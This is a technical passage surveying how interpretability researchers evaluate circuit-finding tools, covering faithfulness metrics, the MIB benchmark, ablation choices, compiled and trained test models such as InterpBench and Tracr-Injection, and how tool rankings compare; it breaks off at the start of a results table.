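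The baseline matters because a fully ablated model does not usually have a gap of zero. If each component takes its value from the counterfactual input, the model behaves as though it had received that input and scores the other answer higher. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 4 and the empty circuit scores "John" above "Mary" by 4, so m(N) = 4 and m(∅) = −4. A circuit that gives both names the same score has m(C) = 0, which is halfway between the two. Its faithfulness is therefore (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, whereas the simple ratio would be 0.

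A score of 1 means the circuit has the same logit gap as the full model. The score can be negative, and it can also exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer.

### Averaging over circuit sizes

The formula scores a single circuit, so, like precision and recall, it depends on the cutoff. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing one by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. They plot f against the proportion of edges kept, k, and calculate two areas:

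CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. In practice, both are estimated by joining the measured points with straight lines and adding up the areas between successive points.

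The following example uses invented numbers, only five sizes, and the same full model and empty circuit as before.

| Proportion of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A: logit gap m | −4 | 0 | 4 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Tool A: faithfulness f | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Tool B: logit gap m | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool B: faithfulness f | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To get tool A's CMD, we take the distance between f and 1 at each size, which is 1, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0. The average distance between sizes 0 and 0.1 is 0.75, which we multiply by the width of 0.1 to get 0.075. The other three intervals add 0.025, 0.03 and 0.05, for a total of 0.18. Tool B has the same values in the first two intervals and a distance of 0 after that, so its CMD is 0.10. Applying the same procedure to f itself gives a CPR of 0.98 for tool A and 0.90 for tool B.

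Tool A scores better on CPR and tool B on CMD. Tool A ranks helpful components first and unhelpful ones last, so its medium-sized circuit does the task better than the model. Tool B's circuit of the same size behaves like the model, which is what we want if the aim is to explain the model.

Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Half of the weight goes to circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, where few people would look for an explanation, and only a hundredth goes to circuits with less than 1%. Suppose that one tool reaches f = 1 with 1% of the edges and another needs 5%. If neither curve leaves the range from 0 to 1, their CMDs can differ by at most about 0.05, although the first tool has found a circuit a fifth of the size. For comparison, randomly scored edges had a CMD of about 0.7 in MIB. For a similar reason, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a score that gives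 more weight to small circuits.

### MIB's tasks, models and private test

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB so that competing tools would face the same prompts on the same models. It has four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete the sentence with the right name | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits | About 75,000 |
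| Multiple-choice questions | Pick the letter for an object's colour, which the prompt states | 260 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer multiple-choice science questions at school level | 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard |

Interpretability researchers had studied IOI and arithmetic extensively. Mueller and colleagues added the other two tasks because researchers had studied them less, so a method tuned to the familiar tasks would have no advantage on the new ones.

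The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Looking for a task's circuit in a model only makes sense if the model can do the task, which rules out some pairings of model and task. GPT-2 small answered 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions about colours.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, such as the same multiple-choice question with its answers in a different order. Tool developers find circuits on a training set, adjust their methods on a validation set and can check their progress on a public test set. They then upload their circuits, and the benchmark's organisers calculate the final score on a private test set that the developers never see. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test data,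 so a circuit that only works for familiar names should do worse.

MIB also has a separate track for tools that look for variables inside a model's activations, and one small model with a known circuit.

This is a much broader test than IOI in GPT-2 small, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the Google DeepMind team. They are mainly interested in behaviour that involves large models, long chains of reasoning and complex environments, whereas each MIB task requires one short answer from a fairly small model.

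### How the score depends on the ablation

The main objection to faithfulness is that the score depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this by keeping the IOI circuit the same and changing details of the procedure that had produced its score of 87%.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
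|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with values from another input instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing between positions | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, instead of averaging first | Substantially higher |

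Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, so ablating exactly those edges was the closest test of their claim. Even this test gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a result would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

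The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can become that large when the full model's own logit gap is close to zero.

These choices also vary between studies. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

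One of the compiled models studied does the same task as `frac_prevs`. In this model, Attention 2 reads the positions from the embedding. If we ablate this edge with zeros, the head loses the positions and fails. If we ablate it with values from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same for every input. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under ablation with values from another input.

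An earlier test of three circuit-finding tools had overlooked this. Its answer key included the edges that zero ablation requires, but the tools ablated with values from another input, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key, adapted two of the tools to work with edges, and got perfect scores for all three. In the previous section's worked example, the same correction would count the edge from the embedding to Attention 2 as false, raising the invented tool's edge AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.95.

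So the objection also applies to compiled models, but it is easier to address there because researchers could find the mistake in the answer key by reading the program. Nobody can look up which of the IOI scores is right.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which question a researcher is asking. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the parts that determine that a name should come next, while under mean ablation it only needs the parts that determine which name. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers unsurprisingly differ, which explains some of the changes in the score. But the score also changed substantially with the order in which a researcher takes averages and percentages, and that order doesn't correspond to any question about the model.

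The IOI experiments rescored one fixed circuit, so they can't show by themselves that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, although Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) cite them as evidence for this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If every method's score moved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Still, the possibility of a reversal is serious enough to justify the software Seth and colleagues built, which reports several different checks instead of a single score.

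### MIB's answer to the objection

Mueller and colleagues publish a fixed set of counterfactuals and use it to evaluate every circuit, so two tools can't get different scores just because their developers used different ablations.

The MIB paper also argues that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the result, including those that make it worse. Some studies searched for circuits with one goal in mind and scored them by the other. MIB therefore has two measures, CPR for the first goal and CMD for the second.

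A shared benchmark makes comparisons between tools much fairer, but it can't show that the chosen counterfactuals test the right thing. It also favours tools that use the same kind of ablation as the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues found, as they had expected, that circuits from such tools scored higher than circuits from tools that used averages. A tool that correctly measured something slightly different would therefore score lower.

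The rest of the field has not settled on one procedure either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same ratio as MIB but with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and mean ablation in a second round as a check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaces the ratio with a measure of how much the circuit's next-token probabilities differ from the full model's. These papers' faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable.

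### How stable the scores are

Even when the ablation is fixed, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how far apart two scores for the same circuit could be when only the sample of test prompts changed. With 200 prompts per sample, the median was 5.6 percentage points. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which applies the same kind of ratio to a model's refusals and its flattery of users, counts a circuit as faithful if it scores at least 85%. If its scores varied by 5.6 points, a circuit that scored 87% on one sample could easily score below 85% on another.

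In one case the difference was about 122 points. The task was to track the contents of two coloured boxes, and the empty circuit had almost the same logit gap as the full model. The denominator, m(N) − m(∅), was therefore close to zero, so small changes in the circuit's output produced large changes in f. Researchers can guard against this by reporting m(N) and m(∅) along with the ratio.

Variation between individual prompts is harder to fix. Using the same circuit for every prompt doesn't fully explain it, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that scores still varied widely when each prompt had its own circuit. In one example, a circuit with just 31 edges had an error of 0.267, and adding more edges raised the error to around 80, even though a larger circuit would normally be closer to the full model. A plausible explanation is that some edges cancel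 each other out, so including one without the other raises the error more than leaving out both. If so, a bad score doesn't always mean that the tool has missed something important.

The circuits may also change when the prompts change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends finding the circuit several times on resampled data and reporting the overlap, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Measuring overlap is useful because two circuits can have similar faithfulness scores but few edges in common.

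*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all of its random sets. This is a weak test, but it shows that the scores are not pure noise and that the tools were picking up something real about the models.

High faithfulness can still be misleading if the model doesn't depend on the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports an example from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On several languages, one method of selecting heads got the highest faithfulness under zero ablation, but removing its heads did much less damage than removing those chosen by a rival method. The selected heads could do the task by themselves, perhaps because switching off all the others removed interference, but the full model could do it largely without them.

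*Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds a test that removes the circuit from an otherwise intact model. This would catch the problem in the Llama example, but backup components make the result hard to interpret. If the model still works without the circuit, the tool may have found the wrong components, or it may have found the right ones and other parts of the model took over.

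## Whether a model can be realistic and still have a known mechanism

People who train a test model in the ordinary way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind. For example, the one-layer sorting models of Weiss and colleagues apparently counted tokens instead of following the RASP program. They can force the model to use a chosen algorithm, but then the training method may be unrealistic, or the algorithm may be one that ordinary training would never produce.

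Supporters of constructed models can answer that using them at least narrows the problem. Researchers who test on real models have to guard against many ways of fooling themselves. When the mechanism is known, most of those worries reduce to whether the test model is realistic enough, and researchers can improve the model step by step until it is.

A sceptic can agree that such models are worth building but object to treating them as an ordinary benchmark. A language model that scores higher on an exam has probably become better at answering that kind of question. But an interpretability tool may score higher on constructed models either because it has become better at finding mechanisms or because its developers have tuned it to the peculiarities of those models. Developers who simply try to raise the score can't tell which happened.

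The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much realism researchers can add to a model before they no longer know its mechanism. Some have started with a compiled model and made it messier, while others have trained a known mechanism into an ordinary network.

### How a tool could exploit a compiled model

A very simple tool could find the right components in the compiled `frac_prevs` model. The program uses one MLP and one attention head, and the other two layers are empty, so their weights are all zero. Listing every component with non-zero weights would identify exactly the right two without running the model. On a trained network, where practically every weight is non-zero, the same method would list every component.

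A tool could take similar shortcuts by relying on the separate dimension for each variable or the lack of superposition. Developers adjust thresholds and default settings until a tool works on their test models, and those settings could come to depend on these peculiarities without the developers intending or noticing it. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers can't use such unrealistic networks to tune the assumptions built into circuit-finding methods.

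### Rotating and compressing the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream is the simplest remedy. Suppose that at some position `is_x` is 1 and `frac_prevs` is 0.5, so their two dimensions hold (1, 0.5). A 45-degree rotation changes these values to about (0.35, 1.06), and neither number has a clear meaning. If the researcher also rotates the weights, the next layer can recover `is_x` by multiplying both numbers by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 1.

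The answer key is therefore still correct, but the variables still lie in perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere with each other, and the empty layers are still empty.

Lindner and colleagues also tried compression, which forces variables to share dimensions. They trained a single matrix, W, that squeezes the residual stream from its original D dimensions into a smaller number, d. Every layer uses W to unpack the stream before reading it and to pack its output before writing. The layers' own weights stay frozen, so training can change only W. It minimises the sum of two terms:

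L = L_out + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

L_out measures the difference between the final outputs of the two models. In the second term, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed model. This term is meant to make the compressed model follow the same steps as the program, since any steps that produce the same final outputs would minimize the first term.

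On `frac_prevs`, compression shrank the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, although going below 6 caused errors. To see what W had kept, Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions. The input dimension for the token "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` were mostly stored in separate dimensions, although `is_x` overlapped with the input dimension for "x", probably because the two carry almost the same information. W had discarded the dimensions for the other letters, which the task doesn't need. It had stored the positions in overlapping directions, which fits the earlier work on toy models, because a token is only at one position and these features therefore never occur together.

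The compressed model seems suitable for a test because it has superposition and researchers know which variables overlap, but it is useful only if it still follows the program. Lindner and colleagues checked this by comparing its layer outputs with those of the uncompressed model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

`sort_unique`, the program that sorts a list of distinct numbers, did not pass. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model has a separate dimension for every place, so in a list of four it stores the third place as (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed model seems to use a single dimension and store the place as a larger or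 smaller number.

If a tool reported that the compressed model represents place as the strength of a single direction, it would be correct, but its report would not match the answer key. An answer key that listed only the heads and MLPs involved would probably still be right, because the frozen layers do much the same jobs as before. So whether the mechanism is still known depends on how detailed a description the test requires.

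Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a chance to learn how networks tend to represent things. I find it more worrying than they do, because it happened even though training could change only one matrix and the loss penalised every departure from the original layers. They mention looser versions, such as using a different matrix at each layer or training other weights as well. These might produce more realistic models but would hold them less closely to the program.

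Compression also preserves some of the old peculiarities. Gupta and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the model's structure and that components whose weights were all zero remain in the compressed model.

### Training a network to follow a program

The alternative is to train an ordinary transformer to follow the program. Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by using counterfactual ablation during training. A researcher first decides which component of the network should hold each variable in the program, then trains the network to match the program's output when the same variable changes in both.

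Suppose a program adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, and the researcher assigns a + b to one attention head. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, the program returns 9. For 5, 1 and 9, its first step gives 6. If we substitute that 6 into the first run, the program returns 6 + 4 = 10. The network should also return 10 when we replace the head's activation with its value on the second input. If the head carried b + c instead, its value on the second input would be 10, and the network would return 2 + 10 = 12. Training would penalise this network, even though it adds correctly when no activation is replaced.

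Gupta and colleagues added a third loss to this method and called the result strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT. Each loss uses a base input, and some also use a source input to supply the replacement activation.

- **The behaviour loss** runs the network normally on the base input and compares its output with the correct answer.
- **The intervention loss** picks a variable in the program and gives it its value from the source input, in both the program and the network. It then compares the two outputs.
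- **The strictness loss** picks a component that has no role in the program and gives it its value from the source input. The output should still be the correct answer for the base input.

The original method has only the behaviour and intervention losses. Gupta and colleagues show why these aren't enough, using a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is meant to compute the result. In the following version of their example, with invented details, node A computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the network adds the three together. The base input is 1 and the source input is 4.

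| Node that takes its value from the source input | Network's output | Output the loss requires | Loss that checks this |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 | Behaviour |
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 | Intervention |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 | Strictness |

This network satisfies the behaviour and intervention losses on every input, but B still affects its output. A tool that correctly reported B as part of the mechanism would be scored as wrong under the answer key. The strictness loss prevents this by penalising the 8 in the last row.

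### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 models trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs, 59 from TracrBench and 26 from GPT-4. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas their Tracr versions usually have one or two. This leaves some heads with no role in the program, which a tool should rule out. Each head in the Tracr version is assigned to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained network.

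The remaining model has six layers with four heads each and does a simplified version of IOI. Its circuit has only three steps, which find the repeated name, pass this information on, and raise the logits of all other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer instead of a single head, so the known circuit is less detailed than the one published for GPT-2 small.

They studied the IOI model and 16 of the RASP models in detail, and trained the 16 until they passed every intervention and strictness check on a separate set of inputs. They then ablated one component at a time, using values from other inputs, and counted how often the output changed. In most of the models, ablating components outside the circuit had no effect, and the largest effect was a change on 9% of inputs. Without the strictness loss, several of these components had much larger effects, as expected from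 the 3x + 2 example.

Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on IOI in GPT-2 small. On average, ablating a component in the published circuit changed the output on 2.8% of inputs, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. These averages leave out the first MLP, because ablating it changed the output almost every time and Wang and colleagues had not studied it. By this measure, the semi-synthetic models have a much clearer boundary between the circuit and the rest of the model, which makes them easier to score tools against but less like a language model.

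### Evidence that the models are realistic

Gupta and colleagues compared their models in two ways with transformers of the same size that they had trained normally on the same tasks.

One comparison used KL divergence to measure the difference between the distributions of the models' weights. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The other comparison used ACDC, a circuit-finding tool that works backwards from the output and removes edges whose ablation has an effect below a chosen cutoff. ACDC was run with many cutoffs, and each model's accuracy was recorded after the components ACDC rejected were ablated. If two models behave alike under a circuit-finding tool, their accuracies should rise and fall together as the cutoff changes.

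| Kind of model | Difference in weights from an ordinarily trained model | Correlation with an ordinarily trained model under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with the strictness loss | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The weights come from the `frac_prevs` models, and the correlations are averages over five tasks. On both measures, training makes the models far more natural than compiling does. Training also seems to make circuits harder to find, since ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr model as on the semi-synthetic one for all but five of the tasks.

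The weight comparison is weak evidence, though. Shuffling the numbers in a weight matrix would destroy the mechanism without changing their distribution. The ACDC comparison is better because it depends on how the model behaves when parts of it are missing. But in both cases the "natural" model is another tiny transformer trained on a single algorithmic task, so the results can't show that the models resemble GPT-2 small, let alone a current language model.

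The models trained without the strictness loss were also slightly more natural than those trained with it, but Gupta and colleagues say the difference is too small to support any substantial claim. If the difference is real, the loss that helps keep the mechanism known also makes the models slightly less realistic.

### Problems with the answer keys

The known circuits look less reliable as answer keys when researchers change the kind of ablation. Gupta and colleagues trained their models by replacing components' values with values from other inputs, and mean ablation gave similar results when they applied it to one component at a time. With zero ablation, however, at least one component outside the circuit affected the output in eight of the 16 RASP models. The worst case was a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far. Half of the components outside its circuit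 changed the output on at least 75% of inputs, and one changed it on every input.

Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss may be part of the explanation. It requires that changing the input to an unused component makes no difference, and a component that always outputs the same vector meets this requirement. Later components can come to rely on that vector, which zero ablation removes. The position edge in `frac_prevs` raised the same issue for compiled models. An answer key of this kind should therefore state which ablation it assumes.

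Ablating everything outside the circuit at once caused more problems. With mean ablation, the models that sort inputs into categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The `frac_prevs` model's answers counted as correct if they were within 0.05 of the original output, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Gupta and colleagues show that 84% of its answers were within 0.25 and 99% were within 0.5. But `frac_prevs` only takes values from 0 to 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 every time.

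They suggest that ablating so many components together gives the model activations unlike any it normally has, which also happens in real models. This is plausible, and it would mean that a correct circuit can get a poor faithfulness score even when researchers built the model around it. The unused components may also contribute to the output jointly, since training for these 16 models changed only one unused component at a time.

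Several circuit-finding methods save time by estimating the effect of an ablation from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every check. They think this could explain why some gradient-based tools did badly on InterpBench. If so, the tools' low scores resulted from how the models were made. A method that smooths its gradients over several points did not have this problem.

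### Models with several tasks

Each InterpBench model does one task, so it has too few features to show much superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several circuits into one model.

They first re-examined the InterpBench tasks and found that some did not work as intended and others only required memorisation. One program, for example, checks whether the length of each word is odd or even, which a model could do by looking words up in a table. The five tasks they considered most robust all belong to the eight models in which outside components mattered under zero ablation. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a clean answer key is easier to get when the model has little to compute.

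They then designed circuits for four tasks, two involving brackets and two involving the removal of repeated letters. To check whether a string of brackets is balanced, for example, the program adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the running total never falls below zero and ends at zero. Even this simple task needed carefully chosen training data, because random strings are almost always unbalanced and a model could score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced".

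In the combined models, the circuits use separate attention heads but share the same MLPs. Every input begins with a token that identifies the task, and one head reads it. This complicated the interventions, because putting the task token from a bracket input into a run on letters makes the program check whether a string of letters is balanced, which makes no sense. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced each unsuitable token with a random one from the right vocabulary.

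They also changed the strictness loss because they suspected a loophole. Suppose two unused heads both copy what a head in the circuit does, and a later MLP ignores whichever head's output differs from the other two. Changing any one head would then have no effect, so the model would pass the original check even though the unused heads were contributing to its output. This would resemble the backup behaviour that made IOI hard to study. In the new version, each unused component has a 50% chance of changing at each step, so two unused heads both change a quarter of the time. Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their main experiments.

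Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that sharing an MLP across tasks would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but they did not have time to check. Each task might instead have ended up with its own neurons, in which case the models would be little harder to interpret than single-task models.

Anders raises a problem with their plan to test sparse autoencoders on these models. If an autoencoder doesn't find the expected features, the autoencoder may have failed, or training may not have put those features into the model. A compiled model would not leave this doubt, but with a trained one, researchers need other evidence about its mechanism before they can blame the tool.

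### Known algorithms in pretrained language models

These models are all far smaller than GPT-2 small. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggested instead taking a pretrained language model and training it until a known circuit performs nearly all the computation for some task. Vergara-Browne and Soto's method, Tracr-Injection, is close to this idea. They trained three algorithms into GPT-2 large, which count occurrences of "x", add whole numbers, and check whether each of several kinds of brackets is balanced.

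The training loss has three parts with equal weight. One rewards correct answers on the task, and another keeps the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to those of the original GPT-2. The third imposes the program by comparing the trained model's residual stream with that of a Tracr model running the same program. A linear map, trained along with the model, converts the trained model's residual stream into the Tracr model's smaller one. At each layer covered by the program, this part of the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the converted vector and the Tracr model's vector.

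GPT-2 could satisfy this loss by storing the program's variables without using them. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the residual stream into two parts after the last of those layers. They keep the part that the linear map reads and replace the rest with the corresponding part from another training example. Later layers can then get information about the current input only from the program's variables.

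The training barely affected the model's performance on unrelated text. Adding noise to the program's part of the residual stream harmed task performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model uses that part. To test whether it also follows the program, Vergara-Browne and Soto compared it on unfamiliar inputs with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on the same tasks without imposing a mechanism.

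| Task | Test | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Inputs like those in training | 99.9% | 100% |
| Brackets | Strings three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | Strings that are almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Counting | Inputs like those in training | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting | Rows containing only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Rows three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
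| Addition | Inputs like those in training | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition | Sums with a chain of carried digits | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

On brackets, the imposed program clearly helped, and the model may well have learned something close to it. On counting and addition, the imposed program made no difference or made things worse. Some of Vergara-Browne and Soto's tests go beyond the inputs the compiled programs support, so the programs couldn't solve them all, and not every failure counts against the method. But a row containing only "x" has no unfamiliar symbols, and a program that counts symbols should handle it. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.

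The model's mechanism may differ from the program's even on familiar inputs. The loss makes each layer contain the right values, but it doesn't require the model to compute later values from earlier ones as the program does. For example, GPT-2 could compute `frac_prevs` directly from the tokens and store `is_x` without using it. Interchange intervention training is designed to rule this out, and Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that future work should impose the program's causal structure as well as its values.

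Until then, their models can't provide a complete answer key. A researcher could fairly expect a tool to find the program's variables on inputs like those in training. It would be harder to fault a tool for reporting a different connection between them, since the tool might be right. Sah's untrained circuits avoid this uncertainty, but a tool might find them too easily.

The training method may also affect how well a tool does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies model organisms, which are language models trained to behave in undesired or unnatural ways and often used as testbeds. It reports that their interpretability depends strongly on how they are trained. Model organisms have a known behaviour but not a known mechanism, so this doesn't directly show that InterpBench has the same problem, but the very small gradients in InterpBench's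 models suggest that it might. Training the same program into several networks by different methods would help to check this, because a tool that really finds the program should do well on all of them.

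## Whether success on constructed models predicts success on real ones

Most people who test tools on constructed models want to use those tools on language models later. Their test scores are useful if tools that do well on constructed models usually do well on real ones, or at least if failure on constructed models is enough to rule a tool out. The scores can guide a choice between tools only if the tools rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of model.

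Finding out whether success on constructed models predicts success on real ones requires running the same tools on both. The clearest comparisons so far involve circuit-finding tools, and most of the evidence comes from one table in MIB.

### How the circuit-finding tools work

Exact edge activation patching is the most direct method. It applies counterfactual ablation to a single edge, records how much the logit gap changes, then restores that edge and moves on to the next. It needs a separate run for every edge, so it is very slow on a large model.

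Exact patching also tests each edge in isolation. Suppose two edges both carry the repeated name and the model needs only one of them. Replacing either one changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the logit gap by 4. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which here is −4 − (0 + 0) = −4. Exact patching measures only the separate effects, so it would give both edges a score of 0.

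**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of every edge at once from a few runs. For each edge, it takes the difference between the values the edge carries on the original and counterfactual inputs, then multiplies it by a gradient, which measures how quickly the logit gap changes with the receiving component's input. The estimate is good if the logit gap changes at a steady rate, but it can be badly wrong if the gap levels off. Suppose an edge carries 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the gap equals the edge's value but can't rise above 2. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers the gap from 2 to 0, an effect of 2. But the gap is flat around 4, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP estimates an effect of 4 × 0 = 0.

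**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points in the same example, at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.4, so the estimated effect is 1.6, much closer to 2. Mueller and colleagues tested two versions. One blends the input embeddings and runs the rest of the network on the result. The other blends the activations inside the network one layer at a time, which takes longer.

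ACDC also patches one edge at a time, but if removing an edge has little effect, it leaves that edge out while testing the rest. In the example with two redundant edges, it would remove the first one it tested and keep the second, because removing the second would then have a large effect. Which edge it reported would therefore depend on the order of testing.

**Subnetwork probing** learns a mask, a set of numbers that control how strongly each component is ablated. Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many components as possible out of the circuit. One version masks nodes and another masks edges. Edge Pruning and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) also learn masks over edges.

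The **information flow routes** method compares what a component writes with the whole vector that a later component reads, without ablating anything. The edge between them scores high if what is written accounts for much of what is read. Suppose the later component reads (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from one component and (1, 0) from another. The absolute values in (3, 1) add up to 4. Subtracting (2, 1) leaves (1, 0), which adds up to 1, so the first edge scores 4 − 1 = 3. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (2, 1), which adds up to 3, so the second edge scores 4 − 3 = 1. Dividing each score by their total gives 75% and 25%. Because the method uses no counterfactual input, it can't distinguish an edge that carries the choice of name from one that carries something else of the same size.

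### Early tests on both kinds of model

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they tested it on two programs compiled with Tracr and on several circuits that people had found by hand in trained models. According to Gupta and colleagues, these tests didn't show a significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, and the two methods got very similar scores against the hand-found circuits.

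Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning in 2024 on compiled Tracr programs, GPT-2 and CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code with 13 billion parameters. Unlike the Tracr programs, CodeLlama-13B doesn't come with a correct circuit, so success has to mean something different there.

A few compiled programs can show that a tool can find a circuit, but they are a poor basis for ranking tools, especially if the programs are so easy that every tool does well. For example, after Miller and colleagues corrected an answer key for compiled models, all three tools they tested got perfect scores. Someone who had seen only those scores would have had no reason to expect the tools to differ on real models.

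### The ranking on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues could draw finer distinctions between tools because their 16 semi-synthetic models were harder than compiled ones. They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and both versions of subnetwork probing on all 16 and compared the tools' edge AUROCs.

ACDC did significantly better than the node version of subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from node subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. ACDC also did significantly better than EAP and the edge version of subnetwork probing. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from either ACDC or the edge version of subnetwork probing.

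Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That is a little too strong, since a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference. The overall ranking also leaves out some variation between models. On one, every tool except EAP did better than ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing on InterpBench's semi-synthetic models, whose circuits are known. Tests on hand-found circuits had not separated the two tools, so this is the kind of result supporters of constructed models hoped for. But ACDC may not be better on language models. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in the semi-synthetic models, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them. If gradients are larger in language models, subnetwork probing might do just as well as ACDC there. The InterpBench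 results alone therefore can't settle whether the ranking reflects a real difference between the tools or a side effect of the training method.

### MIB's comparison

Mueller and colleagues tested the same tools on both kinds of model. They trained one small model, inspired by InterpBench, to follow a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), and scored each tool on it by edge AUROC. On language models, they scored the tools by CMD, the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's. The table gives their IOI results.

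| Tool | Known circuit, edge AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Gemma-2, CMD | Llama-3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
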